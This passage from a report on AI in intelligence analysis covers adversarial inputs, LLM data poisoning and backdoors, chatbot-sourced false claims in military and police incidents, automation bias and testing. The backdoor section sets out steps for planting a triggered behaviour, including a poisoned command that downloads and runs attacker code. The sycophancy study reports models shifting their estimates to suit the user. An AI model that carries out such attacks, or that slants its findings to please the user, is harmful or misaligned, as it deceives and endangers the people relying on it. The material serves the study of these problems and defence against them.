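Attacks are also harder to carry out in the physical world. An attacker with the image file can set each pixel exactly, but a pattern painted on a tank has to work from different distances and angles, in different light, and through a camera he did not choose. Attackers therefore search for a pattern that works on average over many simulated views, which generally requires a larger and more visible change. An altered voice recording faces a similar problem if a microphone and a phone network distort it before the speech model receives it.

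Real attackers often use cruder methods than the invisible, optimised changes tested in laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, some with masks or deepfakes. Laboratory figures may therefore overstate the danger from invisible changes, and they do not measure the danger from disguises or blurred images.

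### How a backdoor works

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. An opponent could try to plant one in an LLM.

1. He chooses a trigger, such as the phrase "before the second harvest", and a behaviour, such as describing military activity as routine.
2. He writes many documents in which the trigger and the behaviour occur together.
3. He puts them on web pages that a developer is likely to collect as training text.
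4. During training, the algorithm raises the probability of the behaviour after the trigger. Because the phrase is rare elsewhere, little other text teaches the model anything different.
5. The developer tests the model on ordinary text, where the trigger doesn't occur, and finds nothing wrong.
6. Months later, an officer uses the phrase on a monitored line.

Step 3 is uncertain because the opponent does not control what the developer collects or discards. Step 4 depends on how many poisoned documents the attack needs, and researchers long assumed that this number would grow with the size of the training set.

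### The 250-document study

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against that assumption. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens.

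Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a short trigger that resembled a computer command, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers tested this on 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured how improbable the resulting text was.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Larger models see more clean text, but they also learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

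Smaller experiments supported the result. The success of a backdoor that made an existing model switch from English to German depended on the number of poisoned examples. The same was true of a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

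The study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a commercial model slant its summaries. It tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning. They did not test whether the backdoor survived the fine-tuning that developers normally carry out. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data at all, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could make that page longer.

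### What later work found

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often text that outsiders post as web comments would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from a large public web archive. They then replaced existing comments with poisoned ones in their own copies and ran the pages through the software that one developer uses to prepare training text. About 72 per cent of the poisoned comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived filtering. The combined probability is

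0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training set would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages. If he posted only on pages that accept comments, he would need about 6,300, provided the archive had collected them all. Automated posting makes either number feasible, but the numbers may differ for other developers, who may collect and filter data differently.

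Graf and colleagues also planted a preference, such as favouring Citroën over Renault, in small models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. When poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, the largest model chose the favoured brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary fine-tuning, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model kept more of its bias, which fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

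A backdoor that produced a dangerous command was more durable. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned the training text so that any file path containing a particular company's name would trigger a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the largest model (4 billion parameters) still gave the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test prompts after clean fine-tuning. Smaller models were less vulnerable. Without a trigger, the models almost never gave the command.

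The result depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Imitation conversations that showed the behaviour achieved 3.2 per cent on the same measure, whereas the 92.7 per cent came from ordinary prose that stated the rule as a fact, for example in a note about a software repair. Such prose is also harder to filter out.

The attacker does not have to insert the trigger himself, because the company's name already appears in the target's files. In the NIST taxonomy, by contrast, a backdoor requires control of inputs both before and after training. An opponent could use the name "4th Brigade" as a trigger in the same way, since it would appear in the reports he wants to influence.

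The number of documents was far above 250. At the study's rates, 0.1 per cent of the training text is about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the model gave the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. The figure of 250 should therefore not be applied to harmful behaviours in general.

The two 2026 studies seem to disagree about whether larger models are safer after fine-tuning. A likely reason is that clean fine-tuning includes many ordinary questions, which can dilute a general preference, but seldom includes the trigger, so a triggered behaviour may persist. The studies also used different models and training methods. A slant that appears in summaries only when triggered falls between the two cases, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether attackers can plant behaviours as durably when those behaviours do not reduce to a fixed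 string.

An attacker who only wants to make a model worse overall needs to poison a larger share of the training data. Halder and colleagues found that the loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. Adding clean text therefore reduces this kind of damage, but it did not stop the backdoors in the 250-document study.

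### When the people being watched write the training data

Retraining is the usual remedy when traffic changes, and Voutaz describes systems that add a new model to a group of existing ones whenever they detect a change. But an agency that retrains on its own collection is training its models on text that its targets produced. Those targets can put poisoned text into the training data just by talking on a line that the agency monitors, without having to get a page past a developer's filters.

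Suppose the agency's labelled file contains 25 messages with the word "sugar", of which 20 were about ammunition. A classifier trained on them will treat the word as a strong sign of relevance. Over the summer, the officers exchange 175 harmless messages about sugar, and analysts correctly label them irrelevant. The share of "sugar" messages that are relevant drops from 80 to 10 per cent (20 of 200), and the next version of the classifier may ignore the word even when it refers to ammunition.

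Vassilev and colleagues call this clean-label poisoning, because the attacker supplies the examples and somebody else labels them correctly. They describe a similar risk in detectors that protect factories and power plants from cyberattacks. Engineers often retrain the detectors on data from normal operation, so an attacker can imitate faulty sensor readings while that data is being collected and train the detector to accept them.

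Poisoning is easier when the training data contains few examples of the target. Vassilev and colleagues report that the number of poisoned examples needed to mislead a model about one subgroup is proportional to the subgroup's size. If an agency has only 25 labelled messages from a unit, a few dozen planted calls could dominate what the model learns about it.

### A target who changes his vocabulary

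A routine change of code words is distribution shift, but if officers change them to mislead someone, the change can be denial, evasion or part of a poisoning attack.

| What the officers do | What it is | Would a fluent listener still understand? | Effect of retraining on correctly labelled recent traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change code words every autumn as routine | Distribution shift | Not until someone works out the code | Helps until the next change |
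| Change code words because they suspect that someone is listening | Denial, aimed at people and models alike | Not until someone works out the code | Helps until the next change |
| Misspell "ammunition" because they know the filter looks for it | Evasion | Yes | Helps until they find another spelling |
| Talk about real sugar for months, then use "sugar" as code | Poisoning, followed by denial | Yes, until the code begins | Makes the filter worse |

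The listener test fits the strict sense of evasion, in which a person still reads the altered input correctly. The NIST taxonomy is looser in practice, since its real examples include disguises that might also fool a person. Timing can help an analyst judge why the officers changed their words. If the changes come shortly after each update of the classifier, and mainly affect the words the new version relies on, the officers may be learning how it works.

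### Countermeasures and their limits

In adversarial training, developers generate altered inputs, attach the correct labels and add them to the training data. The model then resists similar changes, but training takes more computing power and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually falls. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that defeated 13 published defences by designing attacks against each, and another that bypassed ten methods for detecting altered inputs.

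Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. For some inputs, developers can then prove that no change below a certain size will alter the result. This guarantee does not cover a cropped image or a disguise, because those changes are mathematically large even when they look minor.

Developers can also filter poisoned text out of the training data. The share the filter must catch depends on how much the attacker planted. If he planted 250 documents of the gibberish type, removing 60 per cent would leave 100, which was too few in the 2025 study. If he planted 2,500, the filter would have to remove 96 per cent to leave 100. A filter that caught 99.5 per cent of the 500,000 documents in the command attack would still leave 2,500.

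Existing filters are designed to catch poor writing, not malicious content, so in the comment study similar shares of pages survived filtering whether their comments were natural (7.2 per cent) or poisoned (5.5 per cent). Some developers have an LLM rewrite web text before training. This removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from a page's main text, and comparing copies of the page from different dates to find additions.

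Testing the finished model is a weak safeguard. In the command study, poisoned and clean 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 and 58.3 per cent on general benchmarks. Some tools try to reconstruct a hidden trigger, but most assume it is a fixed pattern, and a trigger such as "any path containing a company's name" can take many forms. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's commands before they run. This check would catch a suspicious download but not a misleading sentence in a summary.

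A signed dataset carries a cryptographic signature that shows whether anyone has altered it since its publisher signed it. Some datasets list only web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired address and replace the page before a developer downloads it. A signature over the original text would expose the replacement, but not poison that was there before signing. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, and a publisher's signature on a manipulated copy would still be valid.

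The same limit applies to intercepted calls, which can have a complete and accurate provenance record and still contain what the officers wanted the classifier to learn. In retraining, the agency can use that record to give less weight to lines the opponent probably knows about, but the classifier will then adapt more slowly to real changes on those lines.

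## How a wrong summary reaches a decision

Several people usually handle a wrong statement before anyone acts on it, and any of them could stop it. Public evidence from two recent incidents, one in the US military and one in a British police force, is detailed enough to trace false claims from a chatbot to the people who relied on them.

### The Chinese cargo ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN in September that a chatbot had supplied the claim and that it was false. They relied on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to their questions. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises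 the sequence they described:

1. Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered it into a chatbot.
3. The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
4. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and distributed it.
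5. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned how the analyst had produced it and found the error.

CNN could not find out what the cargo was, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the chatbot invented an item or misread a real one. If it misread an entry in the manifest, such as a vacuum pump, which has both civilian and nuclear uses, a specialist could have corrected the error in minutes by checking that entry. If it invented the item, a reviewer would have had to search all the material to be sure that no source mentioned it.

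CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference may be small. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*.

Accounts differ on who caught the mistake. Ynet credits officials, and The Indian Express credits more experienced analysts. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says it is unclear which checks the report went through before it reached the people planning the operation. So we can't tell whether a routine review caught the mistake late or someone happened to have doubts. One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

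### The football match that never took place

Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, was due to play Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds, decided that Maccabi's fans could not attend. It acted on the advice of West Midlands Police. According to *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, the police's assessment of disorder when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 tipped them towards a ban.

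| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | Police describe the Amsterdam disorder to the advisory group |
| 8 October | The police commander recommends that the group review the attendance of away fans |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks for a clearer rationale |
| 10 October | The commander replies with claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search |
| 16 October | The group bans the visiting fans |
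| 24 October | The group reconsiders, using a police paper that mentions a match between Maccabi and West Ham United |
| 1 December | Chief Constable Craig Guildford tells MPs that the reference to the match came from "social media scraping" and not from AI |
| 6 January 2026 | He tells them that it came from a Google search and that the force does not use AI |
| 12 January | He writes to them that it came from Microsoft's Copilot |

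The fictitious West Ham match could not have caused the original ban, because police added it to their case a week after the ban. The letter of 10 October matters more because the group read it before deciding. In it, the commander said that people "were thrown into the river" and that the disorder was organised and aimed at Muslim communities. Dutch police have since denied that Maccabi fans threw local people into the river, and said that the trouble took place in the city centre, not in neighbourhoods where many Muslims live.

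Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the force's use of intelligence and concluded that confirmation bias had affected its assessment. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for information that fits an existing belief and to give it too much weight. The Home Affairs Committee agreed, and much of the evidence it cites does not involve AI. Police gave great weight to a Dutch officer's remark that Amsterdam would never want Maccabi back, although the Dutch say it referred to clashes between fans and locals. The force did not keep the handwritten notes its officer took during that conversation. Police also held high-confidence intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match, but their presentations focused on the danger from the visitors. They did not consult local Jewish representatives before the decision,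 though they told the group that Jewish community groups had raised concerns.

The paper of 24 October also stated that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers. Guildford later admitted that this was a "professional assumption". The police information that the advisory group received therefore included a number made up by a person and a match made up by Copilot.

The police might well have given the same advice without Copilot, though with fewer false claims. On 8 October, two days before the letter that contained AI material, they had already proposed reconsidering the away fans. Copilot's main effect was probably to supply evidence for a case officers were already making.

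In August 2026 the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member (IOPC, 2026). It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The notices it has served may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. The IOPC says the paper of 24 October underpinned the ban, but that description fits the group's later reconsideration better than its original decision.

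### How a doubtful claim becomes an official one

Readers trust a standard intelligence report partly because of how it looks. This used to be reasonable, because an analyst could hardly fill in the source, date and reliability of each item without looking at the sources. Now an LLM can produce the same layout from any text. The false report on the ship was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and commanders treated it as accurate. The analyst's second use of AI added no information about the cargo but made the claim much more persuasive.

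The reformatting also hid the claim's origin. Officials had to investigate to learn that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Because the chatbot had drawn on secret signals intelligence as well as public information, its inference could be mistaken for something the intercepts had revealed. In Birmingham, staff used Copilot without authorisation and did not at first tell their chief constable, so he took six weeks and three attempts to give MPs the right source.

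People lose track of where claims came from even without AI, as press coverage of the ship shows. The news agency Report (2026) wrote that four sources described plans to intercept the ship, but that only two said armed personnel were preparing to board and two said aircraft were in the air. Ynet attributed all of this to all four sources. TechRadar's headline turned components for a weapons programme into "nuclear arms on board". Researchers make similar mistakes. Hughes and colleagues write that machine-learning models degrade over time in 91 per cent of cases, but Vela and colleagues found this for one particular set of models and datasets. Each retelling dropped a qualification that a careful reader would have wanted. An agency that uses an LLM to rewrite its reports adds more retellings with almost no effort.

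False claims also survive because each person assumes somebody else has checked them. The advisory group accepted the police's account of Amsterdam, although official Dutch reports were available. The Home Affairs Committee suggests that the group's members did not want to second-guess a partner organisation. Simon Foster, the elected commissioner who oversees the force, told MPs that he was satisfied with Guildford's confidence in the intelligence, though his inquiries were continuing. In the same session he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate report that contradicted the intelligence. Before the Minab strike, some staff similarly expected the targeting software to flag outdated records.

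Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to if they rely on one another. Suppose three people review a report in turn, and each would independently catch half of all errors. Together they would catch 1 − 0.5³, or 88 per cent. If each reads less carefully because of the other two and catches only 10 per cent, together they catch 27 per cent, which is less than one careful reviewer would catch alone.

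### Automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without enough checking, differs from the confirmation bias that Cooke found. Both may have occurred in Birmingham, if the staff member trusted Copilot and the officers liked its answer.

In both incidents, however, automation bias can explain only the first step. The analyst and the police researcher knew they were using a chatbot, but the commanders and the advisory group apparently did not know that the claims came from one. Teaching these decision-makers to be wary of AI would not have helped unless somebody had also told them the source.

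Psychologists were studying this bias long before LLMs, often in aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, volunteers performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was mostly but not always right. Those with the aid missed problems it failed to announce and followed its wrong advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported a later experiment in a national security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable.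 How much people relied on the AI also depended on the task's difficulty and their confidence in their own ability.

The participants were members of the public, and identifying an aircraft takes seconds, whereas an analyst may have hours to examine a report. According to Ynet, veteran intelligence officials told CNN they believe younger analysts who are used to AI tools are more likely to trust them without scrutiny. Even with the study's limits, its result complicates that belief, as familiarity may increase trust only up to a point.

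Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots; it’s worse human judgement* (2026) reports a study from early that year in which researchers at the American business school Wharton found that LLM users spent less and less time scrutinising results. Users relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper, also from early 2026, concluded that a popular chatbot's default way of talking to people had much the same effect as showing them evidence for what they already believed, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth". An analyst who consults such a chatbot about a hunch may therefore become surer of it without having learned whether it is right.

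### What British officials said they would trust

Hughes and colleagues asked people in the British system how they would treat intelligence that AI had helped to produce. They held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts and other officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials from several departments responded to an invented election security crisis using outputs from a plausible but fictitious classifier.

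The officials wanted strong assurance about a system's performance and security before basing a serious decision on its output. Without a robust process to provide it, they were generally more confident in AI's ability to identify events than to work out causes. They were also more willing to trust an AI finding when it was supported by a source that did not depend on AI and whose reasoning they could follow. Their technical knowledge varied greatly.

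Requiring independent support is sensible and would have stopped the ship report if commanders had known AI was involved. The officials' greater trust in identification is riskier. It is easier to establish what a thing is than why something happened, but the ship error was a mistaken identification, and a cargo list seems to need no interpretation. The officials also knew the researchers were watching them, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge can change behaviour. Officials in an exercise have time to ask for corroboration, whereas commanders in a war may believe that a ship is about to move out of reach.

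Hughes and colleagues recommend basic briefings on AI for decision-makers and guidance on when analysts must tell readers about its use. However, Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that people with a little knowledge of AI are the most prone to automation bias, so an hour's introduction might make some ministers more trusting of it. Their experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge, so it does not show that teaching has this effect. An agency could test its briefings before relying on them.

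They also warn about anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first information received. In their example, an initial AI-assisted report predicts an imminent attack, and decision-makers continue to see a high threat after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower. Correcting a false report an hour later may therefore not undo its effect.

### Answers that follow the asker's wishes

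An analyst can also get a wrong answer by revealing which answer they want. LLM developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The resulting tendency to please the user is called sycophancy. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether sycophancy affects data analysis as well as conversation.

They generated five years of price records for 50 imaginary hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. They built the effect of the mergers into the data, so they knew the right answer. The mergers raised prices by 10 per cent in maternity, 8 per cent in cardiology and 7 per cent in emergency care, and had no effect in three other departments. The increases were gradual, and the data contained seasonal swings, random shocks and gaps, as real records do.

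The researchers gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all of which could run their own statistical programs. They worded the request in three ways. The neutral version asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. The other two began "I want to show that" and went on to claim either that hospitals raise prices or that they do not. Allen and Peterson repeated each request 30 times per model (15 for Google's models, which cost more to run). They then repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 responses. GPT-5.2, itself one of the 14 models, extracted the conclusions without being shown which model or request had produced them. A human assistant who recoded 46 responses agreed with it almost completely.

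To measure how far a model gave way, they compared its average estimates under the neutral request and under the request to show no increase:

compliance = (neutral estimate − estimate under pressure) / neutral estimate.

A model would score 0.75 if it estimated a 4 per cent rise when asked neutrally and a 1 per cent rise when asked to show no rise. It would score zero if its estimate were the same in both cases.

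The models that were most accurate under the neutral request tended to shift their estimates the most. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply when the user wanted to show no increase, and the best models generally raised theirs when the user wanted to show one. Newer models were on the whole more accurate and less stable. The pattern was the same for the shops.

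Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable analyst sees more ways to do an analysis, and so more ways to reach a welcome result. In their own data, prices had risen by the end of the period by an average of 8.3 per cent in the three affected departments and 4.2 per cent across all six. Two standard statistical methods that average over all departments and the whole period after the merger give 1.8 and 2.2 per cent. A model could report any of these figures honestly if it explained what the number measured. It could also mislead without stating anything false, by choosing the figure that suited the user.

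Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers measured it. A weak model that finds no effect under the neutral request has no estimate to reduce, and a shift may be hard to detect in a model with erratic results. One can also object that "I want to show that" is an instruction to argue a case, much as a client instructs a lawyer, and that the model was right to follow it. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could adapt its presentation or suggest other analyses, but should not change its estimates. Their reply is stronger in intelligence work, because the reader of a report does not see how the analyst worded the request.

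People show similar instability. Allen and Peterson cite a study in which 29 research teams analysed the same data on the same question and reported effects ranging from slightly negative to strongly positive (odds ratios from 0.89 to 2.93). Those teams had no reason to want a particular answer, so human analysts are not a fixed standard for judging the models.

The researchers make this claim only for formal data analysis, not for unstructured judgement. Summarising thirty intercepted messages involves even more choices about what to include and stress, so the effect could be larger there, but nobody has measured it. A commander who already suspects an attack might ask for "the evidence that the 4th Brigade is preparing to move", and the model might include the fuel deliveries and leave out the football matches. Allen and Peterson suggest asking the same question neutrally, in favour and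 against, and comparing the answers. If the answers differ, the request may be shaping the conclusion.

### What checking costs

Agencies don't verify every summary, the remedy people usually propose, because it would take too long. Suppose a team receives 200 machine-written summaries, and each takes two minutes to read and another 20 to verify against its sources. Reading them all takes under seven hours, and reading and verifying them all takes 73. If four of the summaries contain a serious error and verification never misses one, the team spends about 67 extra hours to catch four errors.

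| Summaries verified, chosen at random | Hours, including reading all 200 | Errors found on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 13 | 0.4 | 65% |
| 100 | 40 | 2 | 6% |
| 200 | 73 | 4 | 0% |

If the team verifies a random tenth, it will catch 0.4 of the four errors on average and will most likely find none. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching all four, it would have to verify 198 of the 200.

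At half an hour per summary, an analyst would take 100 hours to write the whole set by hand. The machine saves 93 of those hours with no verification, but only 27 with full verification. Most of the benefit managers hope for therefore depends on leaving most summaries unverified.

As in triage, a clean sample is weak reassurance. If one summary in 50 is wrong, a team that verifies 20 will find no errors about two times in three. It may then verify fewer next time, although from that sample alone the error rate could be as high as 14 per cent. Reviewers also become less attentive, since someone who finds nothing wrong in 49 summaries out of 50 has little reason to read the next one carefully.

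The team can do better by first verifying the summaries that would lead someone to act, for example by boarding a ship. Suppose ten of the 200 summaries are of this kind, and two of the four errors are among them. Verifying the ten takes just over three hours and catches both errors. Errors may well be concentrated in these summaries because dramatic events are rare, so a larger share of the reports announcing them will be false. The report on the Chinese ship would have been among the first to be verified.

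Three Democratic senators asked for more than this in their letter calling for investigations into the ship incident and the Minab strike. They wrote that strong professional standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. On the figures above, that would mean verifying every summary. The volume of use makes this harder. According to TechRadar, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI service, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. At 20 minutes each, verifying ten million answers would occupy about 1,900 people for a year. Many of those answers must concern routine office work that doesn't need this checking, but somebody has to decide which answers do need it.

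### A human makes the decision

Officials often answer worries about AI by saying that a human makes the decision. The ship incident supports this answer. The chatbot could not order a boarding, and the people with that authority examined the evidence and stopped. The Maritime Executive describes the result as merely a misuse of resources. Keeping people in charge also means somebody has to answer for a mistake, as the five people under investigation in Birmingham may have to.

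Defenders can add that people make the same errors without machines. A human invented the 5,000 Dutch officers, and human analysts spread Curveball's stories about Iraqi weapons laboratories. They can also argue that scrutiny increases with the stakes. Few people recheck a routine digest, but many will ask how anyone knows what a Chinese ship is carrying when there is an order to board it.

But human review works only if the reviewers have reason to doubt the claim, access to its sources, enough time and the authority to say no. The officials who examined the ship report eventually had all of these, but only after aircraft were in the air. The advisory group in Birmingham had the authority to refuse, nine days between its first meeting and its decision, and official Dutch reports that it could have consulted. Its chair expressed doubt and asked the police for a better rationale. The police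 replied with more false claims, and the group accepted them. Asking whoever made a claim for more support is a poor way to test it, especially when they can get that support from a chatbot in seconds.

According to Ynet, US officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions, with no single set of rules for how staff must verify AI-generated information before acting on it. Israel National News quoted another source as saying that, in targeting, there is "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian deaths.

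The argument that scrutiny increases with the stakes applies to false alarms, which lead to visible action, but not to false reassurance. If a summary wrongly reports that the 4th Brigade is on leave, no aircraft take off and no official reopens the file. A human has still decided to do nothing, and the error may go unnoticed until a border guard sees the brigade's trucks.

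## Testing and design for reliability

Staff can check only a small share of machine-written summaries, so an agency needs to know in advance how often its summariser makes serious errors and on what kind of material. It also needs a design that makes errors easier to find.

### Tests drawn from the real task

Exam-style tests are a poor guide to intelligence work. Palmieri and colleagues compare two tests of how well LLMs handle cyberattacks. CyberMetric uses multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered 91 per cent correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72 per cent. CyberThreat-Eval follows the workflow of security analysts at Microsoft. Models had to triage 488 articles, search 55 web pages for detail and draft reports. When the reports covered complex attackers, no model wrote one an analyst would accept.

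Scores can also differ between steps of the same job. In another study in the survey, GPT-4 sorted relevant tweets about cybersecurity from irrelevant ones with an F1 score of 0.94. (F1 combines recall and precision into one figure, and 1 is perfect.) But seven chatbots did about 25 per cent worse than specialised models at picking out details such as attackers' names and internet addresses.

An overall error rate hides differences between kinds of material. Suppose reviewers check 900 summaries of Russian text messages and find nine serious errors, then check 100 summaries of phone calls in a dialect and find 15. The overall error rate is 2.4 per cent. If refugees later arrive and calls in the dialect grow to half of all the material, the rate will rise to 8 per cent, although the summariser handles each kind of material as well as before. A manager can foresee this only if the test results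 list each language, source type and period separately. Palmieri and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and found none that evaluated LLMs on non-English material at scale, so an agency would have to produce these figures itself.

Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, reported results by condition. The researchers, from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency, gave 11 LLMs 25 security incidents to investigate and 229 questions to answer about them. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 82 per cent of the questions correctly on average, but it got every question right in only eight of the 25 incidents. Its scores depended heavily on the material and the difficulty.

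| Material | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of a computer's memory | 87% | 85% | 33% |
| Malicious programs and files | 82% | 81% | 42% |
| Network traffic | 88% | 86% | 100% |
| Emails, logs and other items | 94% | 55% | not tested |

Each figure in the "hard" column comes from a single incident. The score of 100 per cent means ten correct answers out of ten, which is consistent with a true rate as low as 74 per cent.

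The researchers also rewrote the questions. The original training exercises asked questions such as which address was responsible for the port scan (a search for ways into a computer), which reveals that a scan took place. The new version asked whether there was any evidence of a scan and, if so, where it came from. Tests of AI on intelligence work need the same care, because a model may do well when asked "when will the brigade move?" without having to work out whether it will move.

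Solutions to the exercises were available online, so the models may have been trained on them. To check, the researchers tested the models on newer network traffic exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 60 per cent of 68 questions correctly and GPT-4o 37 per cent, compared with 69 and 51 per cent on the original network exercises. Jajodia and colleagues conclude that earlier exposure had little influence. With so few questions, the drop could be due to chance, but earlier exposure to the original exercises would also produce a drop.

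Good results on one type of source do not carry over to another. When Jajodia and colleagues asked models whether security alerts about network traffic were genuine, GPT-5 was right on 98 out of 100. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading LLMs on operating system logs. Several models were good at spotting stolen data, but on the other tasks they often reported harmless activity as an attack.

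Anand and colleagues also found that smaller models sometimes matched or outperformed larger ones, and that the same prompt change could help one model and harm another. An agency therefore has to test the whole summariser, and test it again whenever it replaces any part. Simple design choices can also greatly affect performance. In the Canadian study, GPT-5's score on network traffic rose from 75 to 88 per cent when the program gave it the questions one at a time instead of all together.

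### What a clean test proves

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 summaries, chosen at random from the live output, and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰,

which falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.3 per cent. The test therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above 0.3 per cent. If the system writes 50,000 summaries a day, 150 of them could still contain a serious error.

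| Summaries checked, with no serious error found | Highest rate not ruled out | Possible serious errors a day in 50,000 | Hours of checking at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 1,500 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 | 333 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 15 | 3,333 |
| 150,000 | 0.002% | 1 | 50,000 |

These figures assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, a clean test of 1,000 summaries is consistent with an error rate of 0.6 per cent, or 300 a day. The figures also assume that errors are independent. If the 1,000 summaries came from 50 batches of calls, and a bad transcript spoiled every summary in its batch, the effective sample would be 50, and a clean test would rule out only rates above about 6 per cent.

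Repeating a test until the system passes weakens the test further. A summariser with a true error rate of 0.3 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing without an error. If engineers try 20 equally bad versions, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Reusing one sample is worse, because engineers adjust the system to those summaries. The usual safeguard is to hold back a final set of test items that the engineers never see.

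Reporting results separately for each condition multiplies the work. Three languages, three source types and two periods make 18 combinations, and checking 1,000 summaries for each would take 6,000 hours, or about four people for a year. Planted items with known facts reduce the work because software can do some of the checking. An agency could also do the most testing on summaries where an error would do the most harm, such as those that could lead someone to board a ship.

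### Quoting the source for each claim

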